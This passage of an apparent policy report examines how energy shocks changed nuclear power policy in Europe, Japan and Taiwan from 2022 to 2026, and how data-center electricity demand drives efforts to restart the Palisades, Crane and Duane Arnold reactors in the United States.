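| American support for school vaccine requirements | 82 percent | 70 percent | Backlash |

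Emergency powers can also outlast the need for them. In June 2026 HHS decided that COVID no longer justified emergency authorizations, but extended the declaration behind them for another year. The official notice appears in *In Shadow of Pending Lawsuit, CDC Again Recommends COVID Vaccines for Infants* (tuzarapost, 2026), a newsletter post that is otherwise partisan. By the time it ends, the declaration will have lasted more than seven years, although Higgs would need to show that it changed something in the later years.

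Compulsion may explain why vaccines provoked a backlash and telehealth did not. The government suspended ordinary rules for both, but nobody had to see a doctor by video. Telehealth also never became a sign of party loyalty. Contact-tracing apps were mostly voluntary too, but they lacked the satisfied users who keep telehealth going. This explanation is only plausible, because it rests on a few cases from one pandemic.

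The backlash account also leaves out that opposition to the vaccines grew even though the companies supplied much of the evidence that regulators had agreed to wait for. That evidence should have weakened the original objection, but much of the opposition was about consent, trust and political party rather than efficacy.

The decision rule needs correcting because it assumed that R, the weight of the objections, returns to its old level after a shock. Suppose B falls back to 50 and the cost, C, has fallen to 15, but R has risen from 30 to 40. C + R is now 55, more than B, so the technology stops, though it would have continued with R at 30. The same vaccine can then go ahead in Canada and stall in the United States, even if the science and the cost are the same in both.

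## European nuclear policy from the 2022 gas crisis to 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most of Europe ran short of gas at the same time. European governments disagreed about nuclear power, so the crisis comes close to an experiment on how much a sudden need can change. Many governments changed their policies and some changed their laws, but only Belgium has gained years of extra electricity from reactors that its law would have closed. None of the countries that turned back toward nuclear power has begun to build a new reactor.

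### How scarce gas made all electricity expensive

In 2022 European power exchanges held an auction for each hour of the following day. Generators offered electricity at roughly what it cost them to produce one more unit. The exchange accepted the cheapest offers first until it had met demand, then paid every generator the price of the last one accepted. Offers from wind farms and reactors are accepted early because these plants spend little or nothing on fuel, and the last offer often comes from a gas plant. A gas plant turns about half the energy in its fuel into electricity, so when gas costs €30 per megawatt-hour, the plant spends €60 on fuel for each megawatt-hour of electricity. When gas costs €300, it spends €600, and a reactor selling power in the same hour receives that price too.

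Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's imported gas in 2021. It cut deliveries during 2022 and stopped gas flows through the Nord Stream pipeline to Germany at the end of August. The benchmark gas price, set at the Dutch TTF trading hub, rose above €300, according to The Brussels Times' *European gas price peaks at just over €80* (2026). Wholesale electricity in Germany averaged about €465 per megawatt-hour that August, compared with €38 in 2019.

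Reactor shutdowns in France made the crisis worse. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in the pipes of a safety system, and it shut reactors to look for more. Because the 1970s program had used standard designs, a fault in one reactor cast doubt on others of the same type. At the end of August 2022, EDF had 32 of its 56 reactors out of service, some for routine maintenance. French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in 42 years.

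### Germany's fifteen-week reprieve

German law required the last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, to close by the end of 2022. They supplied about 6 percent of the country's electricity. The Greens in the governing coalition wanted to keep two of them in reserve for the winter, while the Free Democrats wanted all three to run for longer. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering that all three be allowed to run until April 15, 2023, and parliament changed the law. The reactors produced about 6.7 terawatt-hours in the extra 15 weeks, a little over 1 percent of Germany's annual electricity use, and then closed.

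The economics ministry, led by the Green politician Robert Habeck, had argued that there was not enough fuel to keep the reactors running, and it brought coal plants back instead. The fuel supplier, Westinghouse, disputes the ministry's argument. Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026) reports the company's claim that it could have delivered sooner but officials never asked. Westinghouse had a commercial interest in selling fuel, but internal emails also suggest that some officials had made up their minds early. On March 6, 2022, ten days after the invasion, one wrote that the nuclear debate had to be over by Tuesday.

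Patrick Graichen, Habeck's deputy at the time, conceded in November 2026 that the three reactors would have provided more electricity at a fairly low running cost. He still refused to call their closure a mistake, because he gives more weight to the risk of an accident. Berliner Zeitung's *Habecks Ex-Staatssekretär räumt ein* cites a 2024 study by the economic research institute IWH, which estimated that wholesale prices from mid-April to December 2023 would have been 1 to 8 percent lower with the reactors running. The effect is small because the reactors produced little of the country's power and gas plants would still have set the price in many hours.

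In June 2026, former plant managers wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz that Germany could and should restart its closed reactors. They relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which lists up to 14 reactors as candidates for restart if dismantling stops in January 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

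Estimates of the cost differ widely. *Jetzt räumt sogar Habecks Staatssekretär Vorteile der Kernkraft ein*, an article in the right-wing newspaper Junge Freiheit, cites the study's figure of €8.5 billion to repair five reactors in about four years, or €1.7 billion each. Berliner Zeitung also reports that the state bank LBBW put the cost for six at €21 to €42 billion, or €3.5 to €7 billion each. Even €7 billion would be about €5,000 per kilowatt for a large German reactor, roughly a third of what Vogtle cost. But nobody has offered to do the work at any of these prices, and the managers admit in their letter that the plants' owners have no interest in it under the present rules.

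Merz had already said in March that reversing the phase-out was impossible, adding "I regret this". Thurau (2026) explains in *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* that a majority for reversal would need votes from the far-right AfD, with which Merz refuses to work. The AfD proposed a restart that same month, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026). Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, reject nuclear power. The parties that favor it hold more than half the seats in parliament but cannot act together, so the political resistance, R in the decision rule, is higher than a count of supporters would suggest.

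### Belgium's ten-year extension

A 2003 law required Belgium to close all seven of its reactors. In March 2022 the government decided to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. To reach a deal with their owner, the French company Engie, the state took a half share in the reactors and assumed Engie's responsibility for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). The deal left the objection about waste unresolved and moved the risk of higher costs from Engie to taxpayers.

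The state also guaranteed the reactors a price of just over €90 per megawatt-hour through a two-way contract for difference. When the market price is lower, the state pays the reactors' company the difference, and when it is higher, the company pays the state the excess. In 2025 the state paid the company €44.6 million. On November 4, 2026 alone, the gap in the state's favor exceeded €8 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal*.

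Belgium's Doel 4 and Tihange 3 reactors already had permission to run until 2025, so the extension added no electricity during the 2022 gas crisis that prompted it. After overhauls, Tihange 3 restarted in July 2025 and Doel 4 in October. Both were running when gas became scarce again in 2026, although nobody had planned for that shortage.

Belgium closed its other five reactors between 2022 and 2025. Doel 3 shut down permanently in September 2022, less than a month after the gas price peaked. In May 2025 parliament voted by a large majority to repeal the phase-out law, including its ban on new reactors. The government now wants to run Doel 4 and Tihange 3 for ten years past 2035.

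The Belgian government has been negotiating since April 2026 to buy all seven of the country's reactors from Engie. The two sides missed target dates in October and November, still disagree about the price, and have set a new deadline of December 12. The Brussels Times reports that Prime Minister Bart De Wever has commissioned a draft law to expropriate Engie. Experts warn that the state would have to dismantle seven reactors and deal with their waste, though only two or three can still produce power.

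### Elsewhere in Europe

Sweden's parliament lifted its ban on replacing old reactors in 2010. The right-of-center government that took office in October 2022 removed the remaining limits on the number and location of reactors, with effect from 2024. In May 2025 parliament passed a law to finance new reactors. In June 2026 the government agreed terms with Videberg Kraft, which plans to build small reactors next to the Ringhals plant. The government will take a 60 percent stake in the company. Mondaq's *EU Nuclear*, a law firm's overview, forecasts the EU's decision on this aid for the second half of 2027. Sweden burns hardly any gas for electricity, but southern Sweden trades power with Germany, and in 2022 electricity prices in southern Sweden were more than twice as high as in the north.

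Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017. The government proposed lifting it in 2024 and sent parliament a bill in 2025. The owner of Beznau, the country's oldest nuclear plant, has decided to run one of its two reactors until 2032 and the other until 2033.

Italians rejected nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011. A framework law of June 2026 would allow it again, but Italy has no operating reactor whose life could be extended. Denmark never built a power reactor, and its parliament excluded nuclear power from energy planning in 1985. In May 2025 the Danish government began to study whether to end that policy. The Dutch governing parties agreed in December 2021 to build two reactors and to keep the country's only existing one, at Borssele, open beyond 2033.

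Spain and Austria did not change their nuclear policies in the 2022 crisis. Spain kept its 2019 schedule to close seven reactors between 2027 and 2035, though the owners of Almaraz, the first plant due to close, asked in 2025 to run it until 2030. Spain responded to the crisis by intervening in electricity pricing. From June 2022, Spain and Portugal capped the gas price that power plants could include in their offers, and electricity customers compensated the plants for gas costs above the cap. Austria had bought about 80 percent of its gas from Russia, yet it kept the ban on nuclear power that followed a 1978 referendum.

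### Japan and Taiwan

Japan and Taiwan import nearly all their fuel and have no neighbors to buy electricity from. By the time Russia invaded Ukraine, Japan had restarted ten of the reactors it stopped after Fukushima. In August 2022 the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, called for more restarts and for new reactors, and a 2023 law let owners exclude years of forced shutdown from a reactor's 60-year limit. Another five reactors had restarted by early 2026, but the safety regulator had cleared all of them before the invasion, so the crisis can have helped only with the last steps, such as winning local consent.

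Taiwan closed three reactors after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the last at the Maanshan plant in May 2025. Four days before it closed, the opposition majority in the legislature changed the law to let reactors run for up to 60 years. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting Maanshan, but the 4.3 million votes in favor fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. The state utility has since been preparing a restart. Before 2026, Qatar supplied nearly a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled for transport by ship.

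### The second shock

Europe had come to depend on liquefied natural gas (LNG) to replace Russian pipeline gas. The American and Israeli war with Iran, which began shortly before March 2026, largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which Qatar's tankers have to pass through. Fakti.bg's *European gas prices rise again amid war with Iran* reports that the war cut global LNG exports by nearly a fifth. QatarEnergy has suspended its delivery obligations until at least the end of December, according to UA.News' *European gas prices rise 2.7% amid Iran uncertainty*.

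The gas prices in the table come from those UA.News figures, The Brussels Times, Euronews' *European gas prices spike above €70 amid renewed Middle East fighting* (2026), EconoTimes' *Dutch TTF Gas Contract Rises 6.6% to €93.29 Amid Gulf Disruptions* (2026) and UA.News' *European gas prices rise to €86 per MWh*. The last column doubles them to show the fuel cost of electricity from a typical gas plant.

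| Date | Gas price (€ per megawatt-hour) | Fuel cost of electricity (€ per megawatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Over 300 | Over 600 |
| November 2025 | About 30 | About 60 |
| August 31, 2026 | Over 70 | Over 140 |
| September 9, 2026 | 81 | 162 |
| October 23, 2026 | 93 | 187 |
| End of October 2026 | 102 | 204 |
| November 17, 2026 | 86 | 172 |

In the second shock, prices have so far reached only about a third of their peak in the first. But EU gas stores were about 70 percent full in mid-November, compared with the usual 90 percent, so a cold winter could push prices higher.

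On March 10, in the second week of the war, representatives of about 40 countries and organizations met near Paris for a nuclear energy summit. No German government representatives were expected, according to Fakti.bg's *The move away from nuclear power was a mistake*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, blamed the fall in Europe's nuclear share from a third of electricity in 1990 to about 15 percent on a "strategic mistake" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Nuclear Energy Summit*). Forès and Fageda (2026), in *Von der Leyen defends nuclear power*, describe the Commission as largely neutral until then. Her remark covers three decades of closures and reactors never ordered, so the small price effect of closing Germany's last three reactors neither confirms nor refutes it.

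The same day, the Commission published its *Strategy for the development and deployment of Small Modular Reactors* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International's *EU unveils SMR strategy* reports that the strategy aims for the first projects by the early 2030s. Separate Commission projections, which draw on industry estimates, suggest that small reactors could reach 17 to 53 gigawatts by 2050. Von der Leyen promised simpler rules and a €200 million guarantee for private investors. The guarantee equals about 0.3 percent of the €72.8 billion that France expects to spend on its next series of large reactors.

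*Another Paris Fall-out* (Joint Project, 2026), written by opponents of nuclear power, points out that the strategy has "zero legal content" and that the industry once promised small reactors for 2020. Even Teresa Ribera, a vice president of the Commission, warned in July that small reactors were still projects and not an available solution (Nicolescu, *Vice President of the European Commission Teresa Ribera warns that modular nuclear*, 2026).

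In September the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, agreed to invest up to €40 million in the Finnish company Steady Energy, according to World Nuclear News' *First SMR funding agreed by European Investment Bank* (2026). Denar's *По 40 години пауза, ЕИБ повторно вложува во нуклеарна енергија* reports that the bank had not financed nuclear generation since 1987. But Steady Energy's 50-megawatt reactor is for district heating, not electricity, and its pilot plant in Helsinki contains no nuclear fuel.

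Germany has responded to the second shock mostly with fossil fuels. The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, plans to let reserve coal and oil plants back into the market until March 2028 (*Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen*, 2026). The federal network regulator has also awarded contracts for gas plants, due by 2031, to cover periods without wind and sun (dpa-AFX, *Wirtschaftsministerin Reiche trommelt wieder für neue Gaskraftwerke*, 2026). Experts in Reiche's own ministry reportedly consider small reactors not ready for the market (ntv, *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW*, 2026).

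### Where most countries stop

The table separates the steps between a change of mind and a new plant.

| Country | Changed position | Changed law | Extended a reactor | Financed a new project | Began construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No, though the chancellor regrets the phase-out | For the reprieve only | Three, by 15 weeks | No | No |
| Belgium | 2022 | 2025 | Two, by ten years | No | No |
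| Sweden | Before 2022 | 2010, 2024 and 2025 | No legal closing dates | Terms agreed, awaiting EU approval | No |
| Switzerland | 2024 | Proposed | Two, by the owner's decision | No | No |
| Italy | After the 2022 election | Framework law, 2026 | None left to extend | No | No |
| Denmark | Under review | No | Never had any | No | No |
| Netherlands | 2021 | Proposed | Planned | Some money set aside | No |
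| Spain | No | No | Owners have applied | No | No |
| Austria | No | No | Never opened one | No | No |
| Japan | 2022 | 2023 | Several, plus five restarts | No | None since 2022 |
| Taiwan | Partly | 2025 | Not yet | No | No |

Most of the countries that changed their position have only passed or proposed a new law. Mondaq also lists a nuclear law in Croatia, a feasibility study in Latvia, an Irish bill to repeal a ban, and a Greek committee, all from 2026. These steps cost governments little money, but a reactor needs a buyer who will pay for decades, and the European Commission must approve any state aid.

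The EU countries closest to building new plants had never turned against nuclear power. The Commission approved Poland's support for its first plant in December 2025, after cutting the guaranteed price contract from 60 years to 40. It cleared aid for one Czech reactor in 2024 but is still investigating a larger plan for two reactors. In March 2026 it opened a similar investigation into France's program. The French state wants to lend 60 percent of the construction cost and guarantee a price of up to €100 per megawatt-hour for 40 years.

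### What the crisis added

Much of this shift toward nuclear power began before the war. The Dutch plan dates from December 2021. President Emmanuel Macron announced six new French reactors two weeks before the invasion, and the Commission had proposed a week earlier to count some nuclear projects as green investments. Elections explain much of the rest. New governments in Sweden and Italy in 2022 and in Belgium in 2025, and a new legislature in Taiwan in 2024, brought in parties that already favored nuclear power. Expensive electricity may have been among the many issues that helped some of them win.

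Belgium in 2022 is the clearest case of a shock changing a decision. The governing parties, including the Greens, had confirmed the nuclear phase-out in December 2021, but three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine they agreed to keep two reactors. However, they had left the final choice until March, so the question was still slightly open when the invasion began.

Germany also had Greens in government and was at least as short of gas. An important difference was that the Belgian reactors had more than three years left when the war began, enough time to negotiate a contract and plan an overhaul, while the German ones had ten months and little spare fuel. A plant is probably easier to save when the shock comes well before its closing date. Austria also depended on Russian gas, but its government did not change its mind, so that dependence was not enough by itself.

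### Delay, cost and Russian fuel

Critics object first that new reactors come too late for the emergencies used to justify them. France hopes to open the first of Macron's six reactors in 2038, 16 years after he announced them. The first gas shock ended much sooner. The gas price fell below €80 in January 2023 and did not return to that level until September 2026. Defenders can reply that two shocks in four years make a third more likely, so a country should prepare before it comes. This is a reasonable argument for building some reactors, but it doesn't justify presenting them as a remedy for this winter's prices.

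The objection about cost is harder to answer. Markus Krebber, who runs Germany's largest power producer, RWE, told Politico that a private company could not invest in small reactors because no supplier would commit to a fixed price and construction time. Carsten Schneider, the German environment minister, argues that a risky technology that still depends on state support after 75 years should give way to better alternatives. His argument is weaker than Krebber's, because wind and solar power have also received large subsidies. From July 2027 the EU will require the same kind of price contract for new nuclear, wind and solar plants that seek public revenue support. But taxpayers take a much bigger risk on a reactor, because they can't stop building after the first few megawatts if it goes over budget.

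Countries that replace Russian gas with nuclear power may still depend on Russia for uranium. France took 39 percent of its imported enriched uranium from Russia in 2025, according to ERR's *Von der Leyen*. Russia supplied about 15 percent of the uranium used in the EU in 2024, behind Canada and Kazakhstan. Macron wants to find other suppliers and enrich more uranium in France. Germany has no reactors left, but it reportedly plans to buy the one-third stake that two German utilities hold in the enrichment company Urenco (Reuters' *L'Allemagne lorgne sur les participations de RWE et E.ON*). Uranium is easier to stockpile than gas. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, so its owner has time to find another supplier, whereas a closed pipeline can cause a shortage within weeks.

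Renewables were quicker to add. The EU installed roughly 100 gigawatts of solar panels in 2022 and 2023, which can produce about 100 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 82 terawatt-hours by which French nuclear output fell in 2022. But panels produce little on winter evenings, when Europe needs gas most. In early November 2026, wind and solar output fell just as colder weather led traders to draw on stored gas, Fakti.bg reports. Batteries can supply power for an evening, but it remains difficult for them to do so through a cold week with little wind.

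Extending the lives of existing reactors avoids much of this dispute. The Commission projects, according to a summary on Mondaq, that EU nuclear capacity will rise from 98 gigawatts in 2025 to 109 by 2050, but fall below 70 if life extensions fail. It estimates that the extensions will cost €36 billion and new large reactors €205 billion. If the €36 billion preserves about 40 gigawatts, the extensions cost roughly €900 per kilowatt, far less than any new reactor. Germany can no longer get capacity at that price, because its reactors would need expensive repairs before they could run again.

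## Data-center electricity demand and American nuclear power

The United States is trying to repair three reactors that their owners had closed for good, as former managers of German reactors want Germany to do. The three are Palisades in Michigan, Crane (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. The new need is electricity, above all for the data centers that train and run AI models. By the end of November 2026 none of the reactors had resumed producing electricity, and the restart of Palisades, the closest to doing so, has little to do with AI.

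### From flat demand to growth

American electricity use grew by about 0.1 percent a year from 2005 to 2020, according to the EIA, because more efficient lights, appliances and factories offset economic growth. Since then it has grown by nearly 2 percent a year. That is slow compared with the 7 percent of the 1960s, but utilities had got used to building little except replacements for old plants.

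Data centers are one of several causes of rising electricity demand, along with new factories, electric heating and electric cars. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that American data centers used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4 percent of the country's electricity use. It forecasts that they will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) expects them to use roughly 420 terawatt-hours in 2030.

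The gap between the laboratory's low and high forecasts is 255 terawatt-hours, about what 32 large reactors produce in a year. Utilities' own forecasts are even less reliable, because developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project and each may count it. The consultancy Grid Strategies added up these forecasts in November 2025 and got a 166 GW rise in peak demand by 2030, but it suspected that utilities had overstated the data-center part by about 25 GW. Tom's Hardware found estimates of Pennsylvania's data-center demand around 2030 ranging from 0.8 to 3.4 GW.

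Scarcity has already raised prices. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants to commit to being available when demand is high. Its auctions set that payment at $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 and $329 for the year beginning in June 2026. A plant of Crane's size would receive about $9 million a year at the first price and about $100 million at the second. A reactor that lost money in 2019 might therefore be profitable today even without a technology company as its customer.

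### Why technology companies pay extra

A technology company loses much more by waiting for electricity than by overpaying for it. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt data center costs $40 billion and is obsolete after five years. Each idle year wastes $8 billion. Paying $100 per megawatt-hour instead of $50 adds about $440 million a year, which is what the company would lose by waiting 20 days.

Climate pledges, as well as impatience, help explain the choice of nuclear power over gas, which can also run around the clock. Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and Google wants to match its electricity use with carbon-free power in every hour. Solar and wind contracts are cheaper, but their output drops at night and on still days. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated in 2024 that Microsoft would pay $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour for Crane's output, compared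 with about $60 for wind or solar power in the same region.

Companies also want to avoid blame for higher household bills. Krishnan reports that Google presents its reactor upgrades with Constellation as consistent with the White House's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" and with PJM's request that large new customers bring their own power. Paying for additional capacity answers that complaint better than buying power from a plant that was running anyway.

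### Palisades: money and permission

Palisades began operating in 1971 and closed in May 2022, nine years before its license expired. Its owner, Entergy, faced cheap gas and expensive maintenance, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*. Holtec International, which makes casks for nuclear waste and had never operated a reactor, was buying the plant to dismantle it.

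The idea of reopening Palisades came from the government. In March 2022, before the plant had closed, Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office, emailed Holtec's chief executive, Kris Singh, a list of the subsidies a restart might attract. He guessed that the repairs would cost up to $1 billion. Holtec applied for federal money about a week after it finished buying the plant that June.

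The eventual support was much larger than Shah had guessed. The Energy Department guaranteed a loan of about $1.5 billion, Michigan contributed $300 million, and the Department of Agriculture awarded $1.3 billion to two rural power cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier, to help them buy the plant's electricity. Holtec has to repay the loan, but the other $1.6 billion comes to about $2,000 per kilowatt of the plant's 805-megawatt capacity. Constellation expects the entire Crane restart to cost slightly less than that per kilowatt.

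No American reactor had returned from decommissioning, and the NRC had no procedure for it. Once an owner permanently removes a reactor's fuel, the license covers only storage and dismantling. In February 2023, Holtec proposed a route through the existing rules. The route required an exemption to allow refueling, a transfer of the license to a company that could operate the plant, restored operating limits and a working emergency plan. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* lists each application and shows that the agency decided the main ones together on July 24, 2025, about 22 months after the exemption request. The next month Palisades regained operating status, which allowed it to receive fuel.

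Three environmental groups sued to block the exemption. According to Nuclear News' *Palisades* (2026), a federal court dismissed the case in 2026 because the law assigns such reviews to an appeals court. The court therefore did not rule on whether the plant is safe.

### Palisades: cracked tubes and a tipped fuel assembly

The worst technical surprise at Palisades was cracked tubes in the steam generators. Thousands of these thin metal tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor through clean water, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. A broken tube lets radioactive water into the steam. In 2024, inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 tubes, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly*.

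Holtec repaired tubes by sleeving, which means fastening a second, shorter tube inside the damaged stretch. It asked the NRC to approve the method in February 2025 and announced in August that it had finished the repairs. The agency was still asking questions at that point and did not approve the method until October 30. Alan Blind, a retired engineer who once worked at the plant, had petitioned the NRC in July, arguing that Holtec had not met the rules for reporting the condition of the tubes.

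The restart date kept moving:

| Forecast made | Expected restart |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | By the end of 2025 |
| December 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Early 2026 | By the end of February 2026 |
| July 2026 | Before the end of 2026, according to Singh |
| November 2026 | Within a few weeks, according to Energy Secretary Chris Wright |

These dates come from Michigan Public, Nuclear News and WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*. Holtec itself stopped giving a firm date after February. In July it still had more than 5,000 tasks to complete, though most were routine. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it asked the NRC three times for exemptions from limits on its workers' hours.

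Workers began loading fuel at the end of August 2026. One fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, tipped 30 degrees after the loading machine released it. The usual machine could not safely pick it up, so Holtec designed a special device and canister. Neighbors objected that nobody had tested the method, but the NRC approved it and the recovery succeeded. When loading resumed, Holtec and the NRC were still investigating why the assembly had tipped.

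All 204 fuel assemblies are now in place at Palisades and the reactor vessel is closed, World Nuclear News reports. The plant is in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 93°C. Holtec still has to finish and test the control and safety systems, bring the water to operating temperature and pressure, start a chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and gradually raise the power. Raising the power alone should take several weeks. The plant has a contract to supply electricity by March 1, 2027, three months after it reached cold shutdown. In August, Holtec's spokesman told WMUK that it was on track to meet that date (*Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor*).

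The deadline coincides with a workplace problem at Palisades that repairs cannot fix. The NRC found a "chilled work environment" in the quality assurance and supplies departments, meaning that employees there may be afraid to report safety concerns. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026) describes Holtec's plan to have independent assessors interview workers in December, report in January and follow up in February. By then the company will be under the most pressure to start the plant.

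Even so, about five years from first proposal to first power would be quick compared with the 13 to 14 years Duke Energy expects for new reactors. Palisades was also a favorable case because it had closed recently, its license had years to run, and Holtec had done nothing irreversible to it.

### How much of this is due to AI?

AI had little to do with the decision to reopen Palisades. Shah wrote to Singh eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Biden administration wanted clean power and Michigan wanted to keep nuclear jobs. The two cooperatives will buy all of the plant's output. AI may have helped keep the project going, however. The Trump administration, which wants nuclear power partly for AI, continued the loan payments while canceling much of Biden's other clean-energy spending.

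The other two restarts, Crane and Duane Arnold, do depend on technology companies. KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* reports that the three plants have a combined capacity of 2.25 GW and federal loans of up to $4.4 billion. Crane and Duane Arnold account for 64 percent of that capacity.

| | Palisades | Crane | Duane Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 805 megawatts | 835 megawatts | 615 megawatts |
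| Closed | May 2022 | September 2019 | August 2020 |
| Main buyer | Wolverine and Hoosier cooperatives | Microsoft, for 20 years | Google, for 25 years |
| Federal loan | About $1.5 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Progress | Fuel loaded | Environmental review finished, license changes pending | Financed, with repairs and approvals to finish |
| Expected restart | By March 2027 | 2027 | Early 2029 |

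Crane needed a grid connection as well as a license. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let Constellation transfer to Crane the right of another of its plants, in Philadelphia, to feed 760 megawatts into the grid, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In September the NRC concluded that the restart would have no significant environmental impact. The license changes under review would let Crane run only until April 2034, about seven years into Microsoft's 20-year contract. Constellation plans to seek an extension to 2054.

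Duane Arnold was due to close in October 2020 because its main customer, Alliant Energy, had found cheaper power. Replacing the reactor, partly with wind, was expected to save Iowans $300 million. A windstorm damaged the plant that August, and its owner, NextEra, did not restart it. Google's contract has since changed the economics of running the plant, and a local cooperative will buy about 50 megawatts.

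Google is also planning a data center nearby, which has angered residents of Palo, where the plant stands. Critics fear that the data center will raise their bills or get priority in a shortage, according to Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026). James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, replies that additional power plants lower rates and that more customers share the fixed costs of the grid. The plant alone would lower rates, but if the data center uses as much electricity as the reactor adds, little will be left to lower them, and the data center may need new power lines too. NextEra's chief executive says Iowa's residential customers are not paying for any of the restart. Federal taxpayers would still lose money if NextEra could not repay its loan.

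### Upgrades and contracts for running reactors

Technology companies also pay for uprates, which are changes to turbines, steam generators and controls that let a running reactor produce more power. Google's deal with Constellation will cost $4.3 billion for 890 megawatts, or about $4,800 per kilowatt, roughly two and a half times the expected cost per kilowatt of the Crane restart. New steam generators may also extend the plants' lives, which would justify some of the difference. A similar agreement for Amazon brings the total to about 1,080 megawatts, according to BIC Magazine's *Constellation secures conditional DOE loan commitment of up to $5B*.

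Larger figures in the announcements often include power the grid already has. Google will buy another 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants for 15 years. In January 2026 Meta announced nuclear agreements for up to 6.6 GW by 2035, about a third of it from reactors already in operation. Contracts with existing plants are valuable because they can prevent closures like those of the 2010s, but they add no electricity for new data centers.

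### New reactors: plans, parts and permits

The most striking candidate for revival is V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where two AP1000 reactors have stood half-built since 2017. The state-owned utility Santee Cooper invited offers for them in January 2025 and chose the investment firm Brookfield, a part owner of Westinghouse. Under terms agreed that December, Brookfield would pay $2.7 billion and Santee Cooper would keep a stake of about a quarter. Brookfield first has up to two years to study whether the reactors are worth finishing. Construction has not resumed, and any builder would need new licenses because the NRC terminated the originals in 2019.

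The same caution applies to the national plan for large reactors. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) made a conditional commitment to lend $17.5 billion for parts that take years to manufacture. It expects the loans to speed up ten large reactors, in five projects, by up to three years. Ordering parts early is a more serious step than a pledge, but the companies must first meet the loan conditions, and a utility can buy a reactor vessel without committing to build the rest of the plant.

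Small reactors have come further in licensing. Late in 2026 the NRC approved X-energy's construction of four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas, as Kovaleski reports in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*. It was the NRC's third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year. The headline is exaggerated, because the permit was the first in nearly 60 years only for reactors of that type. X-energy still needs a license to operate the plant, which will mainly make steam for a Dow chemical works. Amazon has invested in X-energy, so spending on AI may fund later plants of the same design, but this one is not being built for AI.

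Holtec wants to build two small reactors of its own at Palisades and has received $400 million from the Energy Department toward them. Singh says they should produce power by 2031. They may well take longer, since his forecasts for the old reactor, which needed only repairs, were too optimistic.

### The 2025 executive orders

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on May 23, 2025. They set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 GW by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. One order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and decide on any new reactor within 18 months. Another created an Energy Department program to test new designs without an NRC license and aimed to have three running by July 4, 2026. A third treated AI data centers at Energy Department sites as critical defense facilities. Reactors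 built under the department's authority could power them.

Congress had already begun to loosen nuclear regulation. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the fees for reviewing advanced reactors and told the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. Trump went further by challenging the agency's independence. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its five commissioners, without giving a cause.

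NPR reported in January 2026 that the Energy Department had rewritten its internal safety orders for the new test reactors without publishing them. Officials cut hundreds of pages and dropped the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA.

### Were the old rules too expensive?

Supporters of these changes have a serious case. NuScale, the first company to get a small reactor design through the NRC, spent about $500 million on its application before it had a plant to sell. The agency wrote many of its requirements for large water-cooled reactors, and some may be unnecessary for a small reactor that cools itself without pumps. Delay also does harm if people burn coal and gas while they wait. The NRC finished its safety evaluation of Long Mott a month ahead of an 18-month schedule, which suggests that earlier reviews were slow partly out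 of habit.

The dispute over radiation is harder to settle. Regulators assume that cancer risk rises in direct proportion to the dose, with no safe minimum. If a dose of 100 millisieverts adds about 1 percentage point to a person's lifetime risk, one millisievert adds 0.01 percentage points, or one extra case among 10,000 people. Americans receive about three millisieverts a year from natural sources, so an effect that small is very hard to detect. Critics conclude that ALARA makes plants spend money reducing harms that may not exist.

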